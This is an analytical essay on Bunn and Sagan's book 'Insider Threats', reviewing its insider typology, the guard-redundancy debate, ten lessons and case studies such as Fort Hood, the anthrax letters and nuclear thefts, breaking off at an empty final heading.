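# Bunn and Sagan's "Insider Threats": Nuclear Security Culture Research and Its Use in Protecting AI Labs

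## The book, its theory of why organisations miss insiders, and its ten lessons

Matthew Bunn and Scott Sagan's *Insider Threats* (2017) is a collection of case studies about trusted people who harm the organisations they work for. Bunn studies nuclear security at Harvard's Kennedy School of Government, and Sagan is a Stanford political scientist who has written on accidents and nuclear weapons. They wrote mainly for the people who guard nuclear material. But nuclear operators keep their records secret and few serious cases have become public, so the editors took most of their examples from armies, intelligence agencies, bodyguards, banks and casinos.

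The book grew out of a disagreement about guards at nuclear sites. In 2004 Sagan argued in *Risk Analysis* that adding guards could make the sites less secure, and Bunn wrote a reply. Sagan later said in *Insider Threats* (2017), a podcast from Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation (CISAC), that the exchange had made both men aware of how little good evidence there was about insiders. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences held a workshop on the subject at Stanford in December 2011, and a second meeting followed. These meetings led to a pamphlet, Bunn and Sagan's *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (2014), whose title makes fun of the "best practices" guides that nuclear bodies publish.

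The book has an introduction, five studies, and a final chapter that is a version of the guide. Thomas Hegghammer and Andreas Hoelstad Dæhli survey what jihadists have written and done about nuclear facilities. Amy Zegart examines the 2009 shooting at Fort Hood, and Jessica Stern and Ronald Schouten examine the anthrax letters of 2001. Austin Long writes about Afghan soldiers who killed their American trainers, and Bunn and Kathryn Glynn write about theft in casinos and drug companies.

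Bunn's work on the book is part of a longer research programme. He helps lead the Project on Managing the Atom, a group at Harvard's Belfer Center for Science and International Affairs that studies nuclear theft and terrorism, the spread of nuclear weapons and the future of nuclear energy, and publishes recommendations for governments. In one of its surveys, specialists from eighteen countries with weapons-usable material cited incidents far more often than anything else as the reason for their countries' recent changes in security policy. If incidents lead governments to act, that is a reason to write about them.

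### Who counts as an insider

*Insider Threats* defines an insider as a person with authorised access to the things an organisation wants to protect, whether information, people, materials, facilities or equipment (quoted in Banerjee, 2019, *Book Review of "Insider Threats" by Matthew Bunn and Scott D. Sagan*). This covers nearly every employee, whatever their motives. In its 2008 guidance, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear agency, defined an insider more narrowly as an *adversary* with authorised access, and an adversary as someone who commits or attempts a malicious act. Bunn and Sagan object that this wording encourages managers to hunt for traitors and overlook people who do damage through bad judgement.

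The book sorts insiders in two ways. By role, a passive insider hands outsiders information about weak points, an active one does something for them, such as unlocking a door, and a violent one attacks colleagues. The other sorting is by route, that is, by how the person came to be a danger:

- A self-motivated insider acts on an agenda of his own.
- A recruited insider already has the job when outsiders win him over.
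- An infiltrated insider belongs to the hostile group first and takes the job on its behalf.
- An inadvertent insider leaves an opening by mistake.
- A coerced insider is loyal and acts under threat.

The routes matter more in practice, because they decide which defences have any chance. A background check can in principle catch an infiltrator. It has nothing to find in someone who turns ten years after joining, and it is useless against coercion. In Northern Ireland in 2004, thieves took £26 million from the Northern Bank, whose vault opened only if two managers worked together. The thieves held both managers' families hostage, and the managers helped. (Prosecutors later charged one of the two as a willing accomplice, and the court acquitted him.)

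Security culture, the other term the book relies on, means the shared beliefs and habits that decide whether staff treat security as part of their own job. The IAEA defines it more formally as the characteristics, attitudes and behaviour of individuals, organisations and institutions that together support and strengthen nuclear security. This defines culture by its effect and does not specify how to measure it. Eugene Habiger, a retired general who once ran security at the US Department of Energy, told Bunn in 2003 that good security was "20 percent equipment and 80 percent culture". That is a rule of thumb, and nobody has shown how to check the percentages.

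### Why organisations look away

Bunn and Sagan's theory concerns organisations that select an elite by careful screening. Managers of diamond mines and casinos, by contrast, assume that their workers may steal, so they search them and tolerate some petty theft. An elite organisation depends on morale, so its leaders sensibly praise their staff's loyalty, and sometimes compare it favourably with that of rivals' staff. After enough repetition, the leaders come to believe that insiders are a problem only other organisations have. Bunn and Sagan call this NIMO, for "not in my organisation".

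Common habits of mind then protect the belief. Under the halo effect, people assume that a colleague they like is also trustworthy. This is a special case of affect bias, the tendency to assume that something good in one respect is good in others. It helps to explain why colleagues of Bruce Ivins, the army scientist who, on the best available evidence, sent the anthrax letters, dismissed his alarming behaviour as "Bruce being Bruce". Cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding conflicting beliefs, is strongest for the managers who vetted and promoted the person in question. A warning about him also casts doubt on their own judgement, so it is easier to explain the warning away. The illusion of control, the tendency to overestimate how far events depend on one's own actions, lets a manager take the existence of a safeguard as proof that it works. Bunn and Sagan describe a company that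 made radiation detectors for the exits of nuclear sites and was so sure of its product that it gave a visiting security expert a radioactive sample to test it with. He carried the sample through undetected three times out of five.

The way organisations are usually run makes these problems worse. Staff put production before security because following procedures to the letter takes time from the work that earns promotion. Security-minded organisations also keep information in separate units, so no single person sees all the warning signs, as happened with the Fort Hood gunman. When staff believe that everyone in the group is loyal, reporting a colleague feels like betraying the group.

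People also forget past insider cases. When Bunn and Sagan spoke at Lawrence Livermore, an American weapons laboratory, they were amazed at how few of the staff knew about the laboratory's own cases. Nuclear operators have for years had regular channels for sharing reports of accidents and near-accidents, but in their 2014 guide Bunn and Sagan found nothing comparable for security incidents.

Psychologists have good experimental evidence for the biases, and anyone who has worked in a large organisation will recognise the incentives. But the guide doesn't measure how strongly each of them operates in a real security office, and a theory with this many parts can explain almost any missed insider after the event. Biases and incentives also need different remedies. If managers misjudge people because of bias, training and outside reviewers might help. If they ignore warning signs because reporting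 them would harm their own interests, training will do little and the organisation has to change what it rewards. Bunn and Sagan want both kinds of remedy, and they acknowledge that empirical work on nuclear security "is in its infancy".

Their leading case is the murder of Indira Gandhi, India's prime minister. In June 1984 she sent forces against Sikh separatists who had taken over the Golden Temple in Amritsar. Death threats against her and her family followed, and her protectors put extra guards on her residence. H. D. Pillai, the officer in charge of her personal security, said afterwards that the new arrangements had been meant to stop an attack from outside, and that his people had not foreseen one from inside the house. Other officials did suggest moving Sikh bodyguards to the outer perimeter. Gandhi refused, asking how she could claim to be secular if she removed people of one community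 from her own home. On 31 October two Sikh guards shot her. Beant Singh was a long-standing bodyguard and her personal favourite, and Satwant Singh was one of the newly added men. (Sagan told his Stanford audience that a cousin of Beant Singh's was among the new guards and that the killers had conspired to serve on the same detail. The written guide mentions no cousin.)

Bunn and Sagan conclude that leaders should not overrule security professionals for personal or political reasons. This is hard to accept as a general rule. Gandhi had a serious reason for doing so, and removing every guard of one religion from her house would have insulted many loyal people and given some of them a grievance. The case better supports a narrower lesson, that extra guards can themselves be a threat, because the reinforcements brought in to protect her included one of her killers.

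### When more guards mean less security

Sagan had already used the Gandhi case in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), the article that started the exchange with Bunn. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, experts urged Congress to put more guards on American nuclear sites. The proposal relied on redundancy, the engineering practice of adding a second component that does the same job in case the first fails. If two brake circuits each fail one time in ten, and they fail independently, both will fail only one time in a hundred. That calculation works for brakes, but Sagan described three ways in which adding people can go wrong.

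One is the common-mode error, a single fault that disables every component at once. Sagan illustrates it with aircraft engines in a passage that Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* reprints. An extra engine can keep a plane flying when the others stop, but it can also catch fire and destroy them. He assumes that 40 percent of engine failures are of this catastrophic kind. If, for simplicity, each engine fails on one flight in ten, the chance of losing an aircraft with *n* engines is 1 − 0.96ⁿ + 0.06ⁿ, the chance of at least one catastrophic failure plus the chance that every engine fails in the ordinary way. The risk is 10 percent with one engine, 8.2 percent with two, 11.5 percent with three and 15.1 percent with four. Sagan notes that Boeing used an analysis of this type when it settled on two engines for the 777.

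Adding guards raises the chance that at least one will change sides. If, to take an invented figure, one guard in 1,000 would do so, independently of the others, the chance of having at least one such guard is about 1 percent in a force of ten (1 − 0.999¹⁰) and about 9.5 percent in a force of 100. According to a RAND database that Bunn and Sagan cite, guards committed 41 percent of the insider thefts at guarded non-nuclear sites, though that figure means little unless we know what share of the staff were guards.

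Sagan's second mechanism is shirking. Unlike spare engines, guards know that they have colleagues, and each may relax in the belief that somebody else is watching. The third is overcompensation, where people who feel safer take bigger risks. Sagan's example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, lost in January 1986 when cold weather stiffened the rubber O-rings that sealed a joint in its booster rocket. Four senior managers at the booster's manufacturer had wanted to postpone the launch because of the cold. They changed their minds after a NASA official reminded them that the joint had a backup ring, but the cold had weakened both rings. Other scholars blame pressure to launch, or a slow drift in what NASA's engineers counted as acceptable, so *Challenger* is a disputed example of overcompensation.

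Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, accepted that guards affect one another's performance and added further dangers of expanding a guard force. A site that expands in a hurry may overwork its existing guards, skimp on training and background checks, or hold down pay. But he argued that these dangers don't settle whether a particular site needs more guards. Adding guards can also improve performance. Guards at some American plants had told interviewers that they were so outgunned that they would probably run from a terrorist attack, and a larger force might stay and fight. A single traitor could be fatal to a force of five guards facing three attackers but should make little difference in a force of twenty.

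Bunn then showed how much the results of Sagan's model of shirking depend on one assumption. In Sagan's model, a lone guard is 75 percent effective, and each added guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Bunn replaced the subtraction with a multiplication, and also tried a model in which added guards make each other more effective until the force reaches ten. The table gives the chance that the force succeeds, assuming that guards fail independently and the force fails only if they all do.

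| Effect of each added guard on every guard | 1 guard | 2 guards | 5 guards | 6 guards | 15 guards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract 15 points (Sagan) | 75% | 84% | 56% | 0% | 0% |
| Multiply by 0.85 (Bunn) | 75% | 87% | 92% | 91% | 70% |
| Multiply by 0.95 (Bunn) | 75% | 92% | 99% | 99% | almost 100% |
| Start at 10%, multiply by 1.2 up to ten guards, then by 0.95 (Bunn) | 10% | 23% | 69% | 82% | almost 100% |

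No public data showed which of these curves was right. Bunn thought Sagan's was the least plausible, because many sites around the world employ large guard forces and the people who run them evidently do not believe that six guards are worth nothing. He proposed collecting data from the mock attacks that American nuclear sites already stage. These tests would probably miss shirking, though, because guards are unlikely to shirk when they know a test is under way.

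Later work has not settled the question. Yellman (2006), in *Redundancy in Designs*, complained that Sagan's earlier article in the same journal had overstated redundancy's pitfalls. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, built a computer simulation of Sagan's three mechanisms. In it, hiring more guards eventually reduced security by letting in infiltrators, and shirking made the damage worse. Overcompensation did no harm by itself but left the system more exposed to infiltration. Because the model assumes Sagan's hypotheses, the result shows that his argument is internally consistent, but not that real guard forces behave this way.

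Bunn's most useful point is that a small force may not have enough people to apply the two-person rule, under which nobody may be alone with a protected item or act alone on it. If guards turn independently, as the earlier calculation also assumed, the chance that at least one guard in the invented force of 100 would turn is 9.5 percent, and the chance that two or more would is under half a percent. On that assumption, the rule seems well worth the extra staff. But insiders can also turn together. Gandhi's two killers conspired, and a single gang coerced both of the Northern Bank's managers.

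### The ten lessons

The book's closing guide turns this into ten warnings. The third is about red flags, which are behaviour or information that should prompt an organisation to look more closely at an insider.

1. Do not assume that serious insider problems happen only in other organisations.
2. Do not expect background checks to solve the problem.
3. Do not assume that people will read red flags correctly.
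4. Do not rule out several insiders working together.
5. Do not rely on any single safeguard.
6. Do not neglect the organisation's culture or its disgruntled employees.
7. Do not forget that insiders may know the security measures and how to get round them.
8. Do not assume that people follow the security rules.
9. Do not worry only about insiders who mean harm.
10. Do not put everything into prevention and neglect ways of limiting the damage.

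One good case is enough to support some of these lessons, because each is only a warning that something can happen. Aldrich Ames, who spied for Moscow inside the CIA, passed lie detector tests. Robert Hanssen, who did the same inside the FBI, worked in counterintelligence and could search the bureau's database for his own name to find out whether anyone suspected him. The tenth lesson draws on an accident, the 2011 meltdowns at Fukushima. Japanese officials and operators had insisted for so long that nuclear plants were absolutely safe that they had barely prepared for a severe accident.

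The fifth lesson is in tension with Sagan's article, because a second layer of protection is a form of redundancy. The two can be reconciled if the layers fail for different reasons. Bunn and Sagan cite a study of 120 types of tamper-evident seal, which are meant to show whether anyone has opened a container. The testers defeated every type, in about five minutes on average, without being detected by the usual inspections. An unannounced count of the contents therefore adds much more protection than a second seal of the same type, which anyone who can defeat the first can also defeat. The eighth lesson also concerns the rules themselves, because staff who meet pointless rules learn to ignore rules in general. Bunn and Sagan quote one security specialist's estimate that at least 30 percent of the security rules in any large organisation are useless or worse, and they want managers to look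 for such rules regularly and scrap them.

Nearly all the lessons favour more suspicion, and none covers when a manager should stop. Banerjee, in an otherwise warm review, criticises the book for having little on organisations that see threats in everyone. The guide contains one such case, mostly in a footnote. The main text uses Wen Ho Lee, a scientist at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, as an example of a misguided insider who, if his own account is right, took secret files home to make later consulting work easier. Prosecutors had indicted him for stealing weapon designs to share with China, but they never proved it in court, and the judge apologised to Lee for the government's treatment of him.

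## Reconstructions of single disasters: Fort Hood, the anthrax letters and Afghanistan

Much of the evidence behind the ten lessons comes from reconstructions, in which a researcher works backwards from a disaster, through records and interviews, to find out who knew what beforehand and why they did so little about it. The fullest example in the book is Amy Zegart's chapter, *The Fort Hood Terrorist Attack*. Mark Peters, a retired Air Force officer who reviewed the book for the *Air and Space Power Journal*, thought the chapter stood out from the rest.

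### Fort Hood

On 5 November 2009 Major Nidal Hasan, an army psychiatrist, fired about 200 rounds in the building at Fort Hood, Texas, where soldiers prepared for deployment, and killed thirteen people. Counts of the wounded range from 29, in Bunn and Sagan's guide, to 43, which Zegart gave in the CISAC podcast. The Senate's investigators counted 32, and in 2013 a court-martial convicted Hasan of 32 attempted murders. The higher figures probably include people who were hurt but not shot.

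Hasan had hidden very little. *A Ticking Time Bomb*, the Senate homeland security committee's report on the attack (Lieberman and Collins, 2011), traces the signs back to his residency at Walter Reed Army Medical Center, which began in 2003. He questioned whether he could fight other Muslims, and a supervisor twice tried to talk him into leaving the army. For a compulsory lecture on psychiatry, he drafted a talk made up almost entirely of references to the Koran, in which he warned that Muslim soldiers might kill their comrades. His programme director thought him "very lazy" and "a religious fanatic", but passed the lecture, partly because no standards for such lectures existed. Hasan then won a two-year fellowship because he was the army's only applicant and the army did not want to lose the place. In August 2007 he gave a talk on whether the war on terror was a war on Islam, and his classmates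 protested so strongly that the instructor stopped it after two minutes. He told several of them that his religion took precedence over the Constitution, and some of them reported him. He also performed poorly at work, sometimes failing to turn up, and both of his programme directors ranked him in the bottom quarter.

Zegart asks why none of this had any effect. She looks at three systems that could have stopped him: army discipline, army performance reviews, and the counterterrorism investigations the FBI runs with other agencies.

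Discipline failed, in her account, because the army needed psychiatrists. It was fighting two wars and had only 83 percent of the medical officers it required, with the worst shortages in mental health. Removing an officer also took a great deal of a manager's time. One official told her that in those years it was impossible not to get promoted. The army made Hasan a major in May 2009 and moved him to Fort Hood that summer. The officer who arranged the transfer warned a colleague there, "you're getting our worst". (Some of Hasan's superiors gave investigators a more respectable reason, that a large base would have other psychiatrists to keep an eye on him.)

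The performance reviews failed because the army had designed them for deciding promotions. The form consisted largely of yes-or-no boxes, and according to Zegart it had no room for bad news unless the reviewer wanted to block the officer's promotion. Commanders kept franker notes in local files but threw them away whenever an officer moved on, so nobody at the next post could see a pattern. The form's design can't be the whole explanation, because Hasan's reviews also contained prose. One described his work on Islam as having "extraordinary potential to inform national policy and military strategy", and the wish to avoid trouble explains that praise better than the boxes do.

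The counterterrorism investigation began well. In December 2008 Hasan wrote to Anwar al-Awlaki, an American-born cleric in Yemen and a leading figure in al-Qaeda's branch there, and asked whether a Muslim soldier who killed his comrades would count as a martyr. The FBI intercepted the message. Its joint terrorism task force in San Diego, a unit of FBI agents and staff on loan from other agencies, was already investigating Awlaki and noticed that the writer seemed to be an American military officer. On 7 January 2009 the San Diego task force asked its counterpart in Washington, where Hasan worked, to look into him.

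The Webster Commission, an independent inquiry under a former FBI director, reconstructed what happened next. The supervisor in Washington took seven weeks to assign the request, possibly because his staff were busy with threats to President Obama's inauguration. He gave it to an investigator on loan from the Defense Criminal Investigative Service, a Pentagon unit that pursues waste and fraud. The investigator first read it on 27 May, the last day of the customary ninety-day limit, and dealt with it in four hours. He searched some databases, read Hasan's flattering reviews and concluded that the messages were research. He took Hasan's use of his real name as a sign of innocence, because in his experience criminals covered their tracks. He decided not to interview anybody, because interviews might have exposed the Awlaki investigation or damaged Hasan's career.

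Zegart's explanation is that the Washington investigator was the wrong man for the job, and that the Pentagon sent him because his unit was the one it could most easily spare. In *Lessons from Fort Hood and Asking the Right Questions in Orlando*, Zegart (2016) adds that the investigator asked the wrong question. He told San Diego that his office did "not currently assess Hasan to be involved in terrorist activities". That may have been true in May, but he had not considered whether Hasan might become dangerous later. The San Diego agent found the inquiry so thin that he wondered whether Hasan was one of Washington's informants. He had a colleague complain by email, but nobody took the disagreement to FBI headquarters.

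Hasan and Awlaki exchanged sixteen more messages after the two that had prompted the request. Zegart told her Stanford audience that nobody knew these were in an FBI database, because each task force thought the other was watching. The Webster Commission, however, found more worryingly that an agent and an analyst in San Diego did read the later messages. They marked many of them "Not a Product of Interest", but never realised that the writer was the man they had reported to Washington. The software could not group messages by sender, and the analyst had not added Hasan to the spreadsheet he used instead. In the seven weeks after the request, the two reviewed at least 3,000 documents from the Awlaki case. Much of what Hasan wrote was merely odd. He offered a $5,000 prize for an essay in praise of Awlaki, and asked for help finding a wife. Most of the messages had arrived before the four-hour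 check, but the investigator in Washington had no access to the database and did not know it existed. His office's supervisor later said he would have opened a preliminary investigation if he had seen them.

Zegart concludes that Hasan escaped notice mainly because the army and the FBI "operated as they usually did". Their forms, incentives and divisions of labour had once made sense, but they suited other purposes. The Pentagon disciplined nine of Hasan's superiors after the attack, and she argues that when nine people in one chain of command make the same bad decision, the fault probably lies in the system. Bunn, one of the book's two editors, disagrees, at least in emphasis. In *How governments and companies can prevent the next insider attack*, published in The Conversation, he blames the massacre partly on a breakdown of security culture, in which no commander wanted the hassle of disciplining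 Hasan. If Zegart is right, little broke down, and urging commanders to be more vigilant would not have changed much.

Lieberman and Collins put more weight on ideology. They criticised the Pentagon for failing to name Islamist extremism as the threat, and worried that "political correctness" had held Hasan's superiors back. One officer who had reported Hasan believed this. None of the superiors gave it as a reason, though they would have been unlikely to admit it. Several said they had found his views understandable, or his projects useful. Those were errors of judgement, and neither a shortage of psychiatrists nor a badly designed form fully explains them. Zegart's account is still the most convincing of the three, because it covers the FBI as well as the army, and fear of offending a Muslim officer does not explain why the FBI's San Diego office lost track of his name.

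### The anthrax letters

In autumn 2001, somebody posted at least five letters containing anthrax spores to journalists and politicians. At least 22 people caught anthrax and five of them died. The FBI eventually concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a senior scientist at the army's infectious disease institute in Maryland who had helped develop an anthrax vaccine. In their chapter, Jessica Stern and Ronald Schouten ask how he came to be working with anthrax, and attribute it to "a complicated mix of evolving regulations, organizational culture, red flags ignored, and happenstance". ASIS International (2017) quotes this passage in its review.

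Sagan summarised the warning signs for the CISAC audience. Ivins told colleagues that he was worried about his mental health. One of his therapists considered him dangerous, and a junior therapist asked her boss whether she should warn the people he might harm. The boss asked for a full report but did not read it because it was long. Ivins also became obsessed with several women and stalked some of them. One woman at the laboratory told a superior she was afraid he would turn violent, and the superior suggested that she work in another part of the building for a while, since Ivins would soon retire.

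The army had practical reasons to keep Hasan before the Fort Hood shooting, but Bunn thinks Ivins's colleagues had fewer rational grounds for looking away. In their training slides, *A Worst Practices Guide to Preventing Leaks, Attacks, Theft, and Sabotage*, Bunn and Sagan (2018) suggest that Ivins's long-standing eccentricity had "immunized" the institute, meaning that people were so used to his strange behaviour that more of it did not alarm them.

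Ivins killed himself in July 2008, while prosecutors were preparing charges, so no court tried him. The scientific case against him relied on genetic similarities between the spores in the letters and a flask of anthrax in his care. In 2011 a committee of the US National Academies reviewed that work and found the similarities consistent with the FBI's account. But it concluded that the science alone could not establish where the anthrax in the letters had come from, and that the Justice Department had overstated the link to the flask. Prosecutors also had circumstantial evidence, including his unusual late hours in the laboratory before the mailings.

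If Ivins sent the letters, his employer missed the signs of a coming attack, but if he did not, he was a disturbed man who showed the same signs, and anyone who had predicted an anthrax attack from them would have been wrong. Either way, a frightened colleague and a worried therapist had raised concerns about someone who worked with a lethal organism, and those concerns deserved an answer. The case is therefore better evidence about how the people around him handled complaints than about how to recognise a future attacker.

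### Afghan soldiers who attacked their allies

Austin Long's chapter covers what soldiers called green-on-blue violence, attacks by Afghan soldiers and police on the foreign troops who were training them and fighting beside them. Banerjee writes in his review that these attacks skyrocketed in 2014, but that date is wrong. By the coalition's counts they were rare before 2011 and peaked in 2012, when more than 40 attacks killed about 60 of its troops. The number fell to about fifteen in 2013 and to a handful in 2014. (The most famous attack, which killed the American general Harold Greene, did take place in August 2014.)

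In 2012 the coalition's commander attributed about a quarter of the attacks to Taliban infiltration or influence, and commanders attributed most of the others to personal grievances and quarrels. The coalition pressed for stricter vetting of Afghan recruits and more counterintelligence officers in Afghan units. It also posted armed soldiers, known as guardian angels, to protect their comrades whenever they worked with Afghans. In September 2012 it temporarily reduced joint operations with small Afghan units.

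Attacks then fell by about two-thirds within a year. But in the same period the coalition was handing most of the fighting to Afghan forces and sending its own troops home, so fewer foreigners were within reach of an attacker. Without a count of attacks per day of contact, nobody can tell how much of the fall was due to the countermeasures.

Peters found this chapter the least applicable to a nuclear site. That seems right about recruitment, since nuclear operators don't have to build an army quickly during a war. The guardian angels are more relevant. Unlike a background check, an armed colleague offers some protection against both infiltrators and men with a grudge without anyone having to identify the attacker in advance.

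### Shorter cases: Mobley, Hanssen, Snowden and Manning

The closest parallel to Hasan in the nuclear industry is Sharif Mobley, who worked as a labourer at five American nuclear power plants between 2002 and 2008. He could move around them without an escort, except in the vital areas. According to Bunn and Sagan's guide, he called non-Muslim colleagues "infidels" and told fellow union members to "look out" if a holy war came. The rules required them to report such remarks, but apparently none did. In March 2010 Yemeni authorities arrested him as a suspected member of al-Qaeda, and he shot a guard while trying to escape. The case shows that a reporting rule can fail completely at a nuclear plant. But there is no sign that Mobley did any harm at the plants, so the case can't show that reporting him would have prevented harm.

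Robert Hanssen and Edward Snowden illustrate a different problem, the insider who understands the defences. Hanssen searched the FBI's files for his own name, changed how he contacted his Russian handlers whenever he felt investigators getting close, and avoided any post that would have required a lie detector test. Snowden, a systems administrator who leaked a huge quantity of National Security Agency documents in 2013, looked for weak points in the agency's network as part of his job. He arranged a transfer to Hawaii, where the agency had not yet installed its software for spotting unusual activity, and copied the files there with simple tools. Bunn admits that nobody knows whether Snowden chose Hawaii because it lacked the software.

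Bunn's example of a disgruntled insider is Chelsea Manning, an army intelligence analyst who gave hundreds of thousands of secret documents to WikiLeaks in 2010. Manning was often late for work and was struggling with her gender identity in an army that did not let gay soldiers serve openly. When her superiors took away her weekly day off as a punishment, she overturned a table and went for a gun rack, and others had to restrain her. Three weeks later, by Bunn's account, she began downloading files. The timing suggests that resentment played a part, but Manning told her court-martial that she wanted to start a public debate about American wars and foreign policy. She could have had both motives. Bunn also points out that Manning, a private, had access to diplomatic cables from all over the world that her job did not require. Whatever her motive, she would have done much less damage with narrower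 access.

### Hindsight and false alarms

Bunn and Sagan chose nearly all these cases because they ended badly. No chapter covers army doctors who gave alarming lectures but never hurt anyone, or eccentric scientists who were harmless. The cases can therefore show that warning signs often came before the harm, but a manager who has just received a report needs to know how often the same signs are followed by no harm, and a collection of disasters can't show that.

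Hindsight makes matters worse, because everyone now knows which sixteen messages mattered among the thousands that San Diego had to read. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Intelligence Lessons from the 2009 Fort Hood Shooting*, a panel that the Director of National Intelligence convened in 2010 concluded only that several missed opportunities "could have increased the odds" of detecting Hasan. Zegart goes further and says that failure was "by no means inevitable". She answers the objection about hindsight by pointing out that Hasan became radical over six years and in public, that his first message to Awlaki was about killing fellow soldiers, and that agencies were looking for terrorists by then, eight years after the attacks of 11 September 2001. This is a good answer for Hasan, whose superiors had enough evidence to discipline him without predicting a massacre, but it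 doesn't help much when the signs are fainter.

Suppose an organisation has 10,000 staff, one of whom means serious harm, and a warning sign flags 90 percent of such people but also 5 percent of everyone else. It will probably flag the dangerous employee, but it will also flag about 500 innocent people, so the chance that any particular flagged person is the dangerous one is about 1 in 560. A supervisor who dismisses a single report will therefore nearly always be right, which complicates the book's accounts of supervisors who dismissed warnings.

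Combining signs helps a great deal. If a second sign has the same error rates and is independent of the first, only about 25 innocent people will show both, and a person who shows both has about a 1 in 32 chance of being dangerous. With a third such sign, the chance rises to more than one in three. But requiring all three makes the dangerous employee easier to miss, since he has only a 73 percent chance of showing them all. The gain from combining signs is the best argument for Zegart's complaint about the army's local files, because each time a commander threw one away, the next commander was back to judging a single sign. The true gain is smaller than in this calculation, however, because real warning signs are not independent. An angry, isolated person may well show several at once without being a danger to his colleagues.

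Bunn and Sagan pay much less attention to the 500 than to the one, and Banerjee criticises the book for having little on organisations that suspect everybody. Wen Ho Lee's case shows the harm suspicion can do. He spent nine months in jail, mostly in solitary confinement, before pleading guilty to one of the 59 charges against him. The case was also handled badly from a security standpoint. Siegfried Hecker, a former director of Los Alamos, told the editors that he had known of the suspicions for more than a year before the arrest, but had orders to leave Lee's access to secrets alone so that Lee would not realise he was under investigation. The suspicion also outlasted the case. When Sagan told this story to his Stanford audience in 2017, he referred to Lee in passing as "the spy in Los Alamos", although prosecutors had never proved espionage, as his own guide acknowledges.

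The editors address the problem of false alarms mostly in their advice to managers and little in the case studies. The 2018 slides call for investigations that staff regard as "fair and reasonable", and for a balance between vigilance and the trust people need to work well together. The guide recommends offering help before a grievance becomes a security matter, through complaint procedures that lead to action and by dealing with bullying bosses. These measures reduce the harm a false alarm does to the person concerned, but not the number of false alarms, so how many an organisation can tolerate depends largely on what happens first to the people it flags. An organisation of 10,000 people could manage sympathetic conversations with 500 of them, but suspending all 500 would remove a twentieth of its staff and give most of those suspended a reason to resent it.

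## Inspections, interviews and incident counts: what they show about security culture

### Theft and sabotage at nuclear sites

Bunn and Sagan took most of their cases from outside the nuclear industry, but the industry has a few of its own. The materials that matter most are plutonium and highly enriched uranium (HEU), which contains enough uranium-235 to be usable in a bomb. Bunn and Sagan report that in every theft of nuclear material whose circumstances are known, the thief was an insider or had an insider's help. In the other cases, someone took loose material, such as powder, without anyone at the site noticing, and they infer that insiders did that too.

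In one of the first well-documented thefts, Leonid Smirnov, a chemical engineer at the Luch plant in Podolsk, near Moscow, stole 1.5 kilograms of HEU in 1992. *A New Approach to Insider Threat Mitigation*, a 2020 paper by Camp and Williams from Sandia National Laboratories, an American weapons laboratory, describes the case. The collapse of the Soviet Union had cut Smirnov's pay, and a newspaper story about a nuclear theft gave him the idea. He hoped to buy a new stove and refrigerator, and took a little HEU at a time while his colleagues were out of the room. Luch never noticed the loss, and police arrested him only after a chance encounter involving stolen batteries. He had been a trusted employee for many years, so a background check would probably have found nothing, but a strict two-person rule would have made the theft much harder.

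The largest known attempt came in 1998, when a group of insiders at one of Russia's main nuclear weapons facilities tried to steal 18.5 kilograms of HEU, potentially enough for a bomb. The evidence for it is thin. Russia's Federal Security Service announced the case and took credit for foiling it, but did not name the material. The claim that it was HEU comes from a Russian official whom Bunn interviewed in 2000.

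Sabotage has been more common than theft. An American study from the early 1980s counted 32 possibly deliberate acts of damage at 24 reactors and construction sites between 1974 and 1980, and attributed most of them to insiders. In 1982 Rodney Wilkinson, a temporary worker at South Africa's unfinished Koeberg plant, set off explosives on the lid of a reactor vessel. Bunn and Sagan's guide lists this among incidents apparently meant as a message to management, but that description fits poorly because the African National Congress claimed responsibility for the bombing.

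In the most expensive recent case, which is unsolved, somebody at the Doel-4 reactor in Belgium opened an emergency valve in August 2014 and drained the turbine's lubricating oil. This wrecked the turbine and did about $200 million of damage. Nothing suggests that the saboteur wanted to release radiation. Investigators then had to confront an embarrassing earlier case at the same reactor. Ilyass Boughalab, who had access to its vital area, had passed a security review in 2009 and left in late 2012 to fight for terrorists in Syria. He left well over a year before the sabotage, so he can't have opened the valve himself. The US National Academies' *Nuclear Terrorism* (2024), citing a 2016 report by Bunn and colleagues, notes that the Belgian regulator responded with new requirements for defending against insiders.

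Camp and Williams compare seven public cases, including Smirnov, Koeberg and Doel-4. Money was the motive in five of them. They conclude that none of the sites had a strong reporting culture. In three of the seven cases, however, there is no evidence that colleagues knew anything they could have reported. A theft that a colleague's report prevented would also be less likely to become public. Their more useful finding is that most of the insiders misused access they needed for their ordinary work. Software that looks for unusual behaviour may therefore fail to detect this kind of misuse.

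### Why terrorists have said so little about insiders

In *Insiders and Outsiders*, their chapter of the book, Hegghammer and Dæhli found very little discussion of insiders by terrorists, who might be expected to discuss them often if insiders are the main route to nuclear material. Al-Qaeda's leaders had spoken of nuclear weapons as something Muslims should acquire, but hardly ever of attacking nuclear facilities. The one exception among its senior figures was Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, who said in 2002 that he had considered flying one of the planes hijacked on 11 September into a reactor. A search of jihadist internet forums, some with posts going back to 2002, found eight messages showing some interest in attacking nuclear facilities in the West. One of them falsely claimed credit for the North American blackout of 2003 and listed the shutdown of nine reactors among its benefits. According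 to Bunn and Sagan's 2018 slides, the jihadist writings contained nothing about recruiting nuclear insiders.

This is compatible with the theft record, because Smirnov and most of the other thieves were employees who decided on their own to steal for money. Terrorists are potential customers for such people, but they have not started the plots. Hegghammer and Dæhli distinguish four ways a terrorist insider plot can begin: a group plants a member in a facility, a group approaches an employee, an employee approaches a group, or an employee acts alone. They find the first two rare, and think the difficulty of recruiting insiders deters terrorists. They therefore suggest sting operations in which officials pose as corrupt employees, so that terrorists learn to distrust anyone who offers help from inside.

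Silence on public forums, however, is weak evidence about secret plans. Hegghammer and Dæhli also warn that their data on incidents are much poorer for Russia and Pakistan than for the West, and the best-known thefts happened in Russia. Bunn adds that jihadists routinely use insiders, including coerced ones, against other targets, and that Boughalab's case shows they could have had one at a nuclear plant.

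Hegghammer and Dæhli also found that far-right militants had expressed more interest in nuclear insiders than jihadists had. This finding has become more relevant in the United States since the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021. The Stimson Center's *Survey of Threat Landscape Report* (2023) argues that the attack exposed flaws in how the country screens people for sensitive nuclear work. But a site that guards only against extremists would still have missed Smirnov, who was not one.

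### What visitors and inspectors found

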